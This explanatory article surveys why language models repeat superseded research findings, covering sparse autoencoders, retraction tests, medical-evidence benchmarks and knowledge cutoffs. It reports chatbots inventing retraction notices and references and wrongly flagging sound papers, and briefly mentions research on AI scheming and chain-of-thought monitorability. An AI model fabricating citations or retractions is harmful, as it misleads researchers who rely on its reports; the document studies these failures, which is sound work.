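# Revised and overturned alignment findings that language models keep repeating

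## Revised findings and what a language model can know of them

Alignment researchers study how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend. "Alignment" has many definitions, some incompatible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a common one, which covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists cannot yet say what coherent goals or values today's leading systems have, if they have any, so in practice most of the work concerns behaviour. Interpretability researchers look inside the system. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), those in the mechanistic branch try to understand the computations that give a neural network its capabilities, partly to provide more assurance about how the network will behave.

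A revised finding is a published result whose accepted meaning, scope or truth changed after later work. Three well-known cases stand out. The first is the claim that large models have emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and could not be predicted by extrapolating from them. The second concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers have argued over its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects what produced the answer) and, more recently, its monitorability (how well a reader can use it to detect the behaviour that matters). The third concerns the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to represent a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, as a few active features out of many.

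In all three cases, researchers corrected the original claim, and later work qualified the correction. A language model can therefore make a mistake by repeating the original claim or by presenting an early correction as final.

### What a model learns from text

A language model assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write the probability of a passage s as a product, which in slightly simplified notation is:

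p(s) = ∏ᵢ p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the tokens before it. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that define it, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. This objective doesn't label sentences as current or superseded, so the network is trained in the same way on a 2024 blog post that praises a method and a 2025 paper that finds fault with it.

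Language models acquire factual knowledge as a by-product of training, through repetition. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to the training text and tracked the probability that the model gave them. Knowledge accumulated through many small updates, which gradually decayed unless the fact appeared again. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports the effect of repetition in models with 360 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

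Those figures probably do not carry over to a large commercial model, or to a claim as complicated as "this method works, but only for some jobs". The dependence on repetition looks more general. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that, across languages, how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. A revision is a separate fact, so a model that has seen the original claim a thousand times still has to see the revision often enough to learn it.

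A model answers closed-book when it relies on what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. Search can give the model newer text, but it doesn't change the model's parameters.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, its training data contains nothing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also publishes a second date, through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. In one version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has training data through July 2025, but its second date is January 2025. In a 2026 version of the page, the gaps between the two dates range from zero to five months. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date that a model's knowledge of a given subject actually reflects, which is often earlier than the stated cutoff.

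Research on sparse autoencoders shows why the gap matters. The best-known negative results came out in the first half of 2025, roughly between Claude Sonnet 4.5's two dates. Its training data probably contained some discussion of these results, but much more of the enthusiastic discussion from 2023 and 2024. Jørgensen and Hansen published their partial defence of the method in May 2026. That was too late for Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data, so the model cannot recall it closed-book, however the user words the question.

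### How a finding's standing changes

The most formal change is retraction, in which a journal or the authors withdraw a paper. *Amending the Scientific Record*, a guide from the publisher MDPI, quotes the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which defines retraction as a way to alert readers to articles so seriously flawed that they cannot rely on the findings and conclusions. At least fifty papers by the German researcher Joachim Boldt have been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*.

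When a paper is retracted, there should be one notice that says so and explains why. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* explains that COPE's updated guidelines ask journals to publish this notice as soon as possible, with specific details and outside any paywall. Overturned alignment findings rarely get such a notice. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) complain in *Position* that machine learning conferences mostly lack an official process for correcting or withdrawing flawed papers. Many results also never go through a conference or a journal.

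The corrections can be just as informal. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered its opinion of sparse autoencoders in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in a post of research snippets they did not consider a good fit for a paper. Another group changed its verdict between one forum post and the next. Its *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* calls the results "now substantially more negative" than those of a few months before. So a model usually has no single notice of the revision to learn from, only pieces spread over posts, papers and comments, while the original claim is repeated in many places.

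Most revisions are far less severe than a retraction. One kind is a failed replication, in which someone repeats the work and does not get the published result. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for turning documents into numerical representations. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, but its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible.

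Sometimes the data are sound but the interpretation changes. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, claimed that representations like those in the mammalian brain emerge naturally in artificial networks that learn to track their own position. The representations did appear, but Schaeffer and co-workers later traced them to the researchers' subtle design choices rather than the task.

A result can also survive with a narrower scope. In 2024 a *Nature* paper promoted the view that generative models will degrade swiftly as they train on the output of earlier models, an effect known as model collapse. Critics showed that the conclusion depends on training each new model only on the output of the one before. With a more realistic mixture of real and synthetic data, they found little or no degradation. Collapse still follows from the original assumption, so "refuted" would be the wrong word.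 (This is the critics' own account: several of them are co-authors of Schaeffer's paper.)

Findings can reverse in larger models, which is a particular hazard in a field where the systems keep growing. Suppose, as an invented example, that models agree with users' mistakes more often as they grow to ten billion parameters, but that the trend reverses in models ten times as large. The first measurements would still be correct, but the conclusion everyone drew from them, that bigger models flatter more, would be wrong.

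A correction can also need qualification. In 2025 Wu and colleagues introduced AxBench, a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. They concluded that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen then used labelled data to choose which features to steer with, and on the same benchmark the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning. The autoencoders still did not match plain prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen present their work as only a partial rebuttal.

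### Four faults in an answer

An outdated answer presents an earlier version of a revised finding as the current view. This can happen because the model didn't learn of the revision, either because it appeared after the training cutoff or because too little text discussed it. In that case, the model cannot do better without consulting outside sources. It can also happen when the model did learn of the revision but leaves it out. For example, when a user asks about a famous paper, the model may summarise the paper without mentioning that its finding was later revised.

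A reader cannot tell from the answer alone which of these two faults caused it. Retraction Watch describes an experiment in which ChatGPT assessed retracted or otherwise disputed articles and never mentioned the retractions or disputes, which either fault could explain. Asking directly what later work found is more informative, because the question prompts a model that did learn of the revision to mention it.

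Over-correction is the opposite error, in which the answer treats a finding as refuted when later work only narrowed it or is still disputed. People do this too. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the interpretability researcher agarriga mentions talking to people who say that SAEs don't work, and calls this an overcorrection. Such opinions also appear in training text.

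The remaining fault is reporting a revision that never happened. Retraction Watch also reports a test in which 21 chatbots had to pick out the retracted papers from a list of references. They missed many, and they labelled some of Boldt's papers as retracted when they had not been. Readers who have learned to be suspicious of old findings are rather vulnerable to this fault, because they expect to hear of retractions.

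Sparse autoencoders make the differences easier to see. Suppose that someone asks, "Are sparse autoencoders a good way to understand and control language models?" The three answers below are invented for illustration. An outdated answer might run:

"Yes. They are the most promising tool in interpretability. They split a model's activations into clean concepts, and researchers can turn a concept up or down to control what the model writes."

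This answer would have seemed a fair summary of opinion in 2024. Anthropic had found a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction inside a model and used it to make a chatbot that kept bringing up the bridge. But the answer doesn't compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large evaluations in which sparse autoencoders failed to beat simple baselines at detecting a given concept or at steering a model towards one.

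An over-corrected answer might run:

"No. Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders in 2025, found that they don't work and gave up on them. The field has moved on to simpler methods."

Smith and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one labelled concept. The team also made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. But in the same post they denied that the method was useless, said that they had not committed to giving up on it, and kept it as a tool for tasks such as debugging datasets. Anthropic has since experimented with sparse autoencoder features as practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026.

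A current answer, as of December 2026, might run:

"How useful sparse autoencoders are depends on the task. If you can already name the concept you want to detect, a linear probe is usually at least as good and needs much less compute. Prompting still works better for steering, although choosing features more carefully greatly improved the autoencoders' results in a 2026 study. They may be most useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Researchers still disagree about how well the autoencoders recover the features a model uses."

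The distinction between known and unknown concepts comes from Peng and colleagues, who use it to reconcile the negative results with the positive ones. They argue for it, but it is not settled, hence the "may". The disagreement in the last sentence is also unresolved. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic test with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features, even while explaining 71% of the variance in the data. In October 2026 the method was still the subject of a critical survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026).

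The current answer is longer and less definite than the other two, which is fairly typical of revised findings. It will also become outdated, so anyone scoring a model's answers needs a dated answer key. The answer that deserves full marks in December 2026 includes a study that did not exist a year earlier.

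## How often models repeat superseded science

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of how often language models give outdated answers about revised alignment findings, such as those on emergent abilities, chains of thought or sparse autoencoders. Researchers have measured how models handle retracted papers and how well their medical answers follow changes in the evidence. These results are only analogies for alignment research, and most come from old or small models.

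### Retracted papers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment mentioned earlier, in which ChatGPT assessed disputed articles. They started from more than 56,000 papers flagged by Retraction Watch or Scopus and picked those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. Of the final 217 papers, about two thirds had a plain retraction notice, and most of the rest had a correction, a replacement or a published expression of concern.

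In September 2024 the team gave ChatGPT 4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, the title and abstract of each paper. They asked it 30 times per paper to grade the research from one star to four, using the guidelines of Britain's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned that a paper had been retracted or had other problems. For 73% of the papers, the average grade was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

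The instructions did not mention retraction, so this experiment tests only whether the model mentions it unprompted. Two of the abstracts turned out to be retraction notices, and the model had graded those papers at 1.01 and 1.13 stars before the team excluded them. Evidently it did mark a paper down when the notice was part of the text. Its training cutoff of October 2023 does little to explain why it did not mention problems with the other papers, because only eight of the 217 first drew serious criticism after that date.

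Thelwall and colleagues also extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive: some 44% called the claim true or probably true, 10% consistent with research, and 13% partly true. Only 1% called it false.

A retracted claim can still be true, because retraction only removes one paper's support for it. Unless other research settles the matter, the claim's status is unknown, so some of the positive answers may be right. At least one was wrong: the model affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil is a forgery and the claim was retracted in 2012.

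However, the model's answers expressed doubt about or rejected five of the claims all ten times, and three of those five concerned COVID-19. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model had either been trained on a great deal of text about the topics of these claims or been given safeguards for them.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models without web access whether papers had been retracted. The test used the 161 papers from the earlier set that were retracted before October 2023. Thelwall meant this as a best case, because the papers were famous enough that news of the retractions had probably appeared many times in the training text, and each model's training data ran at least nine months past the last retraction. GPT OSS 120B recognised only 29 of the 161 papers as retracted (18%), Gemma 3 27B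 recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

All three models flagged the same 14 papers, while independent guesses at the same rates would overlap on fewer than one, so the correct answers were not just luck. But the explanations were usually wrong in their details. Gemma correctly flagged a famous paper on superconductivity and gave data fabrication as the reason. The journal's notice lists different reasons, including the provenance of the materials and how the researchers processed their data.

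The prompt may have made the models look worse than they were, because it told them to answer the question about each paper "from its title and abstract". When a model wrongly cleared a paper, it often gave the reason that the supplied text did not mention a retraction. This suggests that the models looked for a notice in the abstract instead of using what they had learned. The choice of papers made this a best case, but the prompt's wording probably did not, so 12 to 18% may understate what the models had learned.

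False alarms were rare when Thelwall ran the same check on 34,070 sound papers from eight journals. Given the full text, the models wrongly reported a retraction in 55 of roughly 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. (Almost as many answers again were missing or in the wrong format.) Given only the title and abstract, they did so 28 times, or about 0.06%. Some of these false reports included elaborate invented notices, one of which named the wrong journal, alleged plagiarism and cited the COPE guidelines.

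Part of the difficulty is that models are bad at recognising individual papers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave models the titles and abstracts of nearly 1,000 of the most cited papers of 2021 and asked them to guess the journal. ChatGPT 4o-mini was right 33% of the time and the more capable GPT-4.1 57% of the time. A model that cannot match a highly cited paper to its journal is unlikely to connect the paper with a retraction notice. More capable models should do better, but even GPT-4.1 made many mistakes.

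### Chatbots and research tools

Most people use these models through a chatbot, often one that can search the web, and some chatbots do considerably better than the figures above. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, pointed out the retraction in about half of its answers, and Grok 3 did so in about a third. DeepSeek-V3 never did, but it had little opportunity because it used a retracted paper only once and made up a reference in 82 of its 93 answers. None of the three called any of 20 sound papers retracted. In a smaller test described in the AI Incident Database, GPT-4o answered questions drawn from 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. It referred to retracted papers in five answers and advised caution in three.

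Hammer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, compared the free versions of nine tools between June and September 2025. Six were general chatbots, including ChatGPT 5, Claude and Gemini, and three were research assistants (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus). The researchers tested the tools on 15 papers: the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it was retracted and why.

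A tool got a pass for a paper only if all five answers were correct. ChatGPT 5 did best, with 8 passes out of 15. The other general chatbots had 4 to 7, and the research assistants had none. In the overviews and lists, the tools included 2 to 8 of the 15 retracted papers without a warning. Asking the same question twice changed the rating in about 3% of cases for the most consistent tool and 25% for the least consistent.

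Under the strict pass mark, an answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without stating that it was retracted counted as wrong. With 15 papers, a difference of one or two passes means little. The complete failure of the research assistants is harder to attribute to strict scoring or the small sample. Hammer and colleagues suspect that several of these tools rely on static databases that miss recent retractions. If so, searching a collection of papers doesn't help much unless the collection is up to date.

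False alarms were far more common in the test of 21 chatbots mentioned earlier, which Retraction Watch attributes to Konradin Metze and colleagues. Of the 132 references on their list, 50 were retracted papers by Boldt, 50 were papers by Boldt that still stand, and the other 32 were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers and about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes.

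The gap between 18% and 4.5% suggests that the chatbots were partly judging papers by their author's reputation. The format may have added to the errors, since asking a chatbot to mark the retracted papers in a list implies that there are some. When the researchers retested seven of the chatbots three months later, they got hedged answers for the first time, which described a paper as "worth double-checking" or "likely" retracted. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice.

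### Medical answers that changed

Retraction is unusual. Medical evidence more often changes gradually as new trials come in, which is closer to what happens in alignment research. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built two sets of questions from the Cochrane Collaboration's systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question, weigh their quality and draw an overall conclusion. Cochrane updates many of its reviews, so the same question can have several answers from different dates.

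MedRevQA is a dataset of 16,501 questions built from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into one of three verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). Two annotators checked a random sample of 100 and judged 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts correct.

In this collection, 1,535 questions had more than one review, and the verdict changed on 512 of them. These 512 make up MedChangeQA, and the annotators checked every verdict in it by hand. One question asks whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary tract infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers called for better studies, so the verdict was "not enough information". By 2019 the reviewers had concluded that the drugs may help, although the benefit may be small, and the verdict became "supported".

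Eight models answered the questions closed-book. Vladika and colleagues then scored the answers to the 512 changed questions twice, first against the old verdicts and then against the latest ones. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision P (how many of the model's "supported" verdicts, for example, are right) with recall R (how many of the truly supported claims it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

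They calculated it for each of the three verdicts and took the average.

| Model | Released | F1, old verdicts | F1, latest verdicts | Answers matching the old verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | January 2025 | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
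| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | November 2024 | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | August 2023 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | February 2024 | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Six of the eight models scored higher against the old verdicts than against the latest ones, though for Mistral the difference is negligible. The exceptions were Llama and OLMo. In the published abstract, Vladika and colleagues write that all the models show memorised outdated knowledge "to some extent", which is milder than the "consistent reliance" in their preprint.

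Even the milder wording overstates what these scores show. With three verdicts to choose from, a model that guessed at random would get an F1 of about 33 against either set of verdicts and would match the old verdict a third of the time. Most of the models scored close to that. They did better on the full set of 16,501 questions, with F1 scores from 36.5 to 45.7, so they had some general medical knowledge but very little about the questions where the verdict had changed. "Supported" is also the latest verdict for 221 of the 512 questions but was the old verdict for only 152, so a model that tends to answer "Supported" will look more up to date without having any more knowledge.

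Two other findings in the paper are better evidence of a lag. When the researchers read the models' explanations, outdated references were the most common reason for a wrong verdict, and the models often cited reviews many years old. Average scores on the full set were also lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' training data ran into 2023, so their cutoffs cannot explain most of that decline. It may be partly because more has been written about older reviews.

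The researchers tried supplying newer text by adding the abstract of the top search result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to the prompt. This raised the F1 scores of five models by between 3 and 16 points, but the best score was still only 42.

### How far the results apply to alignment research

None of these percentages is a good estimate for a leading model in December 2026. The two Thelwall studies of retraction used a small model from 2024 and three open-weight models that run on local hardware. The medical test included models with as few as seven billion parameters, and its newest model dates from January 2025. The chatbot studies tested free products as they were in 2025. Work on newer models has begun. HoangHa's dataset *retraction* contains answers that GPT-5.2 gave about retracted and sound papers without web access, apparently in February 2026. But it is only a table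 of answers, and it also concerns retraction.

Age aside, retraction is much easier to label than the revisions in alignment research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that do scientific work, which in words is:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations that support a claim)

Public records of retractions are enough to calculate the score. The paper estimates that a system that cites widely may often score around 0.998, simply because retractions are rare. The tests above deliberately used retracted papers, so they show how a model handles such a paper, not how often an ordinary user will come across one. Nobody could calculate an equivalent score for alignment research, because the field has no register of revised findings. These findings probably come up in ordinary questions more often than retracted papers do, since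 they include several of the field's best-known results.

The dispute over scheming, where an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, is a typical example. Several research groups have published experiments that seem to show scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares this work with the early attempts to teach apes language, which failed partly because of researcher bias and a lack of rigour. It argues that the methods used so far do not support strong claims either way. If a language model has trouble picking up a retraction that newspapers covered, it may well miss a challenge like this.

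The scoring is also hard to apply to alignment findings. Thelwall and colleagues counted "partly true" among the positive answers to a retracted claim, but for many revised alignment findings "partly true" is the best short answer. The medical verdicts have no category for a method that works for some tasks and not others. The most common change in MedChangeQA was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so an outdated answer would usually be too cautious. In the alignment cases, researchers mostly started with a confident claim and then narrowed it, so an outdated answer is more likely to be too confident.

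Models may do better on alignment than on the retraction tests, which depend on linking a problem to one particular paper, something models do badly. A model can learn that researchers disagree about sparse autoencoders without remembering who published what. ChatGPT 4o-mini's caution about COVID-19 fits this explanation, though safeguards could also account for it. If this explanation is right, models should handle a prominent, long-running dispute better than a correction that appeared in one forum post.

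Over-correction is even less well measured. The false alarms in the retraction studies are only loosely related to it, with rates from about 0.1% to almost 18% depending on the set-up. A follow-up test is more suggestive. Thelwall asked the same three open-weight models whether published papers contained "clear errors" in their methods, and between 58% and nearly 100% of the usable answers were yes, depending on the model and the journal. Thelwall manually checked 30 papers and found the alleged error plausible and potentially serious in only two. The same models had almost never called a sound paper retracted, so how critical they were depended heavily on the question. A user who asks what is wrong with an alignment finding might get an over-corrected answer for the same reason, but nobody has tested this.

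Two other projects come close to the missing test. *ScienceMeter* (2025) evaluates methods for updating a model's scientific knowledge, including whether the model keeps what it knew and learns new claims. It was not designed around reversals, and it mentions contradictions between new claims and past findings only as a theoretical possibility. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of how to make models unlearn claims, includes questions from computer science, the field most alignment research belongs to. It also gives an example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, confidently repeating a superseded claim.

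## Why a model gives the older version

A model may give the older version of a finding because the revision appeared after its training data ended, or because its knowledge of the subject stops well before that date. The training text may also repeat the original claim far more often than the correction, or the model may have learned both versions and still produce the old one. Several of these causes can contribute to the same answer. Most of the evidence concerns simple facts, such as who holds an office, because researchers can date them exactly.

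### Revisions that came after the cutoff

A model cannot learn in training about a paper that did not exist yet, and its answer may give no sign of being out of date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, an indirect question about whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action. That level had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, two months after the model's stated cutoff. The model answered from older, less protective American standards and expressed no doubt about whether they were current. Nothing in the question suggested that the answer might have changed recently, and the same is true of most questions about research findings.

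Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence reveals outdated facts. They used dated entries in Wikidata, a public database, to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairpersons and company owners. A fact counted as "drifted" if its answer had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. They used AUROC to measure how well various scores separated drifted facts from stable ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen drifted fact scores higher than a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing gives 0.5.

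Existing methods, which use a model's uncertainty, consistency or internal signs of truthfulness, reached only 0.49 to 0.56. A linear probe trained specifically to detect drift reached 0.80 to 0.93 on six models. The facts changed after the models were trained, so the probe cannot be detecting the change itself and presumably responds to signs that a fact was likely to change soon. Chatbot users cannot see a model's activations, and a confident answer is no evidence that the information is current.

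### Knowledge that stops before the stated cutoff

To locate a model's effective cutoff, Cheng and colleagues find which dated version of a text the model predicts best. Their measure is perplexity, which for a passage s of N tokens is:

perplexity(s) = p(s)^(−1/N)

Here p(s) is the probability the model assigns to the passage. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that resembles the training data usually has lower perplexity.

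The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version, discarded the most extreme values and averaged the rest by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Pythia and two other models trained on a dataset called the Pile best fitted the versions of Wikipedia from March 2020, the same date as the Wikipedia copy in the Pile. But the RedPajama model best fitted the versions from mid-2019, even though its training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was almost four years earlier than the date of that copy.

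To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for near-copies of the Wikipedia pages and matched each one to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the copies in RedPajama dated from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A crawl from 2023 contains much old text, including Wikipedia pages as they stood in 2016.

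Developers try to remove duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. Old versions therefore accumulate, while the official recent copy typically appears once. The Pile avoided this problem because it used relatively little of Common Crawl and deliberately included its Wikipedia copy three times. In a version of Pythia trained without the extra copies, the sharp low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. This is fairly direct evidence that repetition helps determine the effective cutoff.

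The same thing probably happens with writing about alignment. A 2023 blog post praising sparse autoencoders can turn up in a 2026 crawl, as can any copy of it. However, perplexity measures how familiar the wording is, and most of a page's wording stays the same from month to month. Perplexity does not show which facts a model will give when asked.

Pęzik and colleagues tested models' answers to 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events between 2021 and 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer, and an algorithm was used to find dates at which the scores dropped abruptly. The researchers could then compare the cutoff measured this way with the cutoff the developer stated and the one the model gave.

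| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own claim | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |

GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05. The second drop is close to Anthropic's stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first may mark the end of an initial round of training, after which Anthropic added less newer text.

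There are reasons to doubt that reading of the first drop. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" when unsure, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about the period between the two drops, compared with 29% for the period before, so some of the first drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge. Eleven models from nine developers also have their first drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and so many training schedules seem unlikely to have coincided. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the models may share a source of web data that has less material from then on.

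The comparison is more convincing as evidence that asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years before the measured cutoff and almost three years before the developer's.

### Older claims appear more often

Models also need repeated exposure to a fact to learn it, as the training studies described earlier found and *LMEnt* (2025) confirms. Corrections start at a disadvantage because older work has had longer to spread. Vladika and colleagues, who drew their medical questions from Cochrane reviews, searched for every review's title in Dolma, the open dataset used to train the OLMo models. The average number of mentions fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews, but the researchers did not check whether the most-mentioned reviews were the ones OLMo repeated.

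*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that the stated cutoff does not fully explain why a model gives the older version. The researchers gathered clinical guidelines that the same organisation had issued more than once on the same topic, and used language models to extract recommendations that had changed. From these they built TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions. Each offers the current recommendation, the old one, two wrong but plausible alternatives and "I don't know".

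GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the old one 15% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose them 55% and 25% of the time. When the researchers grouped the questions by the year of the current guideline, accuracy fell roughly linearly for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop at the models' cutoffs. The models were already worse on guidelines from the years just before the cutoff than on guidelines from well before it.

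Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training text, but they offer this only as a plausible explanation and did not count mentions. Newer guidelines might also be more detailed, or the questions about them might be harder.

However, when Guan and colleagues changed the question to ask what the earlier guideline had recommended, naming its year, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for the current guideline. If models simply recalled older text better, they should have done well on these questions. Guan and colleagues suspect that training erases some of the older knowledge. Alternatively, the models may largely ignore the year and answer as they would if no year were named.

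A further test at least partly supports the second explanation. The researchers asked whether each recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model with a good sense of dates would switch from the old recommendation to the new one when the guideline changed. GPT-5 switched at the right point in fewer than 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers fluctuated without a coherent pattern.

A guideline from 2010 is generally better known than one from 2022, but when a guideline has two versions, models usually give the later one. The amount written about each version probably matters more than its age, and in alignment research, more has often been written about the original claim.

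### Models that have learned both versions

Sometimes a model stores the newer fact but does not give it in its answer. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) call this parametric temporal conflict, because both the older and newer facts are stored in the model's parameters. They assembled 8,746 records from Wikidata of one person replacing another as head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson or head coach between 2010 and 2024. They tested four open-weight models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. All four were base models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

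For each record, the researchers compared the probabilities of the old and new names under a plain question ("Who is the head coach of this team?") and a dated one ("As of 2022, who was the head coach of this team?"). If q is the plain question and c is the date, a conflict requires that:

P(old | q) > P(new | q), but P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

The model is more likely to give the old name than the new one when the question has no date, but much more likely to give the new name when the question includes a date.

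Before counting conflicts, Hossain and colleagues checked that the model had learned the new fact. A record passed only if the model, given the dated question, assigned the new name an average log-probability of at least −3 per token, which is a typical probability of about 5% per token. This is a fairly low bar, especially since the later parts of a name are often easy to predict from the first. Even so, only 28% of the records passed for the smallest model and 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers treated the rest as cases where the model lacked the new fact.

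Among the records that passed, the smallest model still gave the old answer in 4.1% of cases, the next two in 7.1% and 8.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 10.3%. The models differ in training data as well as size, so these results do not show that larger models have more conflicts.

These rates are low compared with how often the models favoured the old name. Given the plain question, they assigned it the higher probability in 53 to 54% of all 8,746 records, which is about chance for a choice between two names. Confirmed conflicts made up only about 2% of those cases for the smallest model and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. So for most of the old answers, this test did not show that the model had also learned the newer fact.

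The researchers got firmer evidence that the conflicts are real by intervening in the models' computation. They ran the dated question, copied the last token's activations at one layer, and inserted them while the model processed the plain question. At the most effective layer, this switched the model's answer to the new name in 72 to 85% of the conflicts. The model's parameters didn't change, so the new name must already have been available in them.

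For three of the four models, conflicts were most common for changes from 2020 and 2021. That would make sense if the models had learned long-standing replacements thoroughly and the latest ones barely at all. For changes in between, they would have learned both names, but the old one would still dominate. However, Hossain and colleagues tested the role of repetition only indirectly. The conflicts also differed greatly between models. Of the 1,287 records that produced a conflict in at least one model, only six did so in all four. A list of topics on which one model gives old answers may therefore be of little use for another.

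In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and then continued training on the same sentences with a different answer. When asked for the cure, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they still said yes, and they also accepted the new one. The second round of training had included no statement that the old answer was wrong.

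Real corrections often have the same gap. A paper that reports a better method for detecting harmful prompts may not mention every earlier claim it undermines. A model might therefore repeat the older claim when asked "Is it true that abilities emerge suddenly in large models?" but give the newer account when asked "What is known about how abilities appear as models grow?", so the second question may be better.
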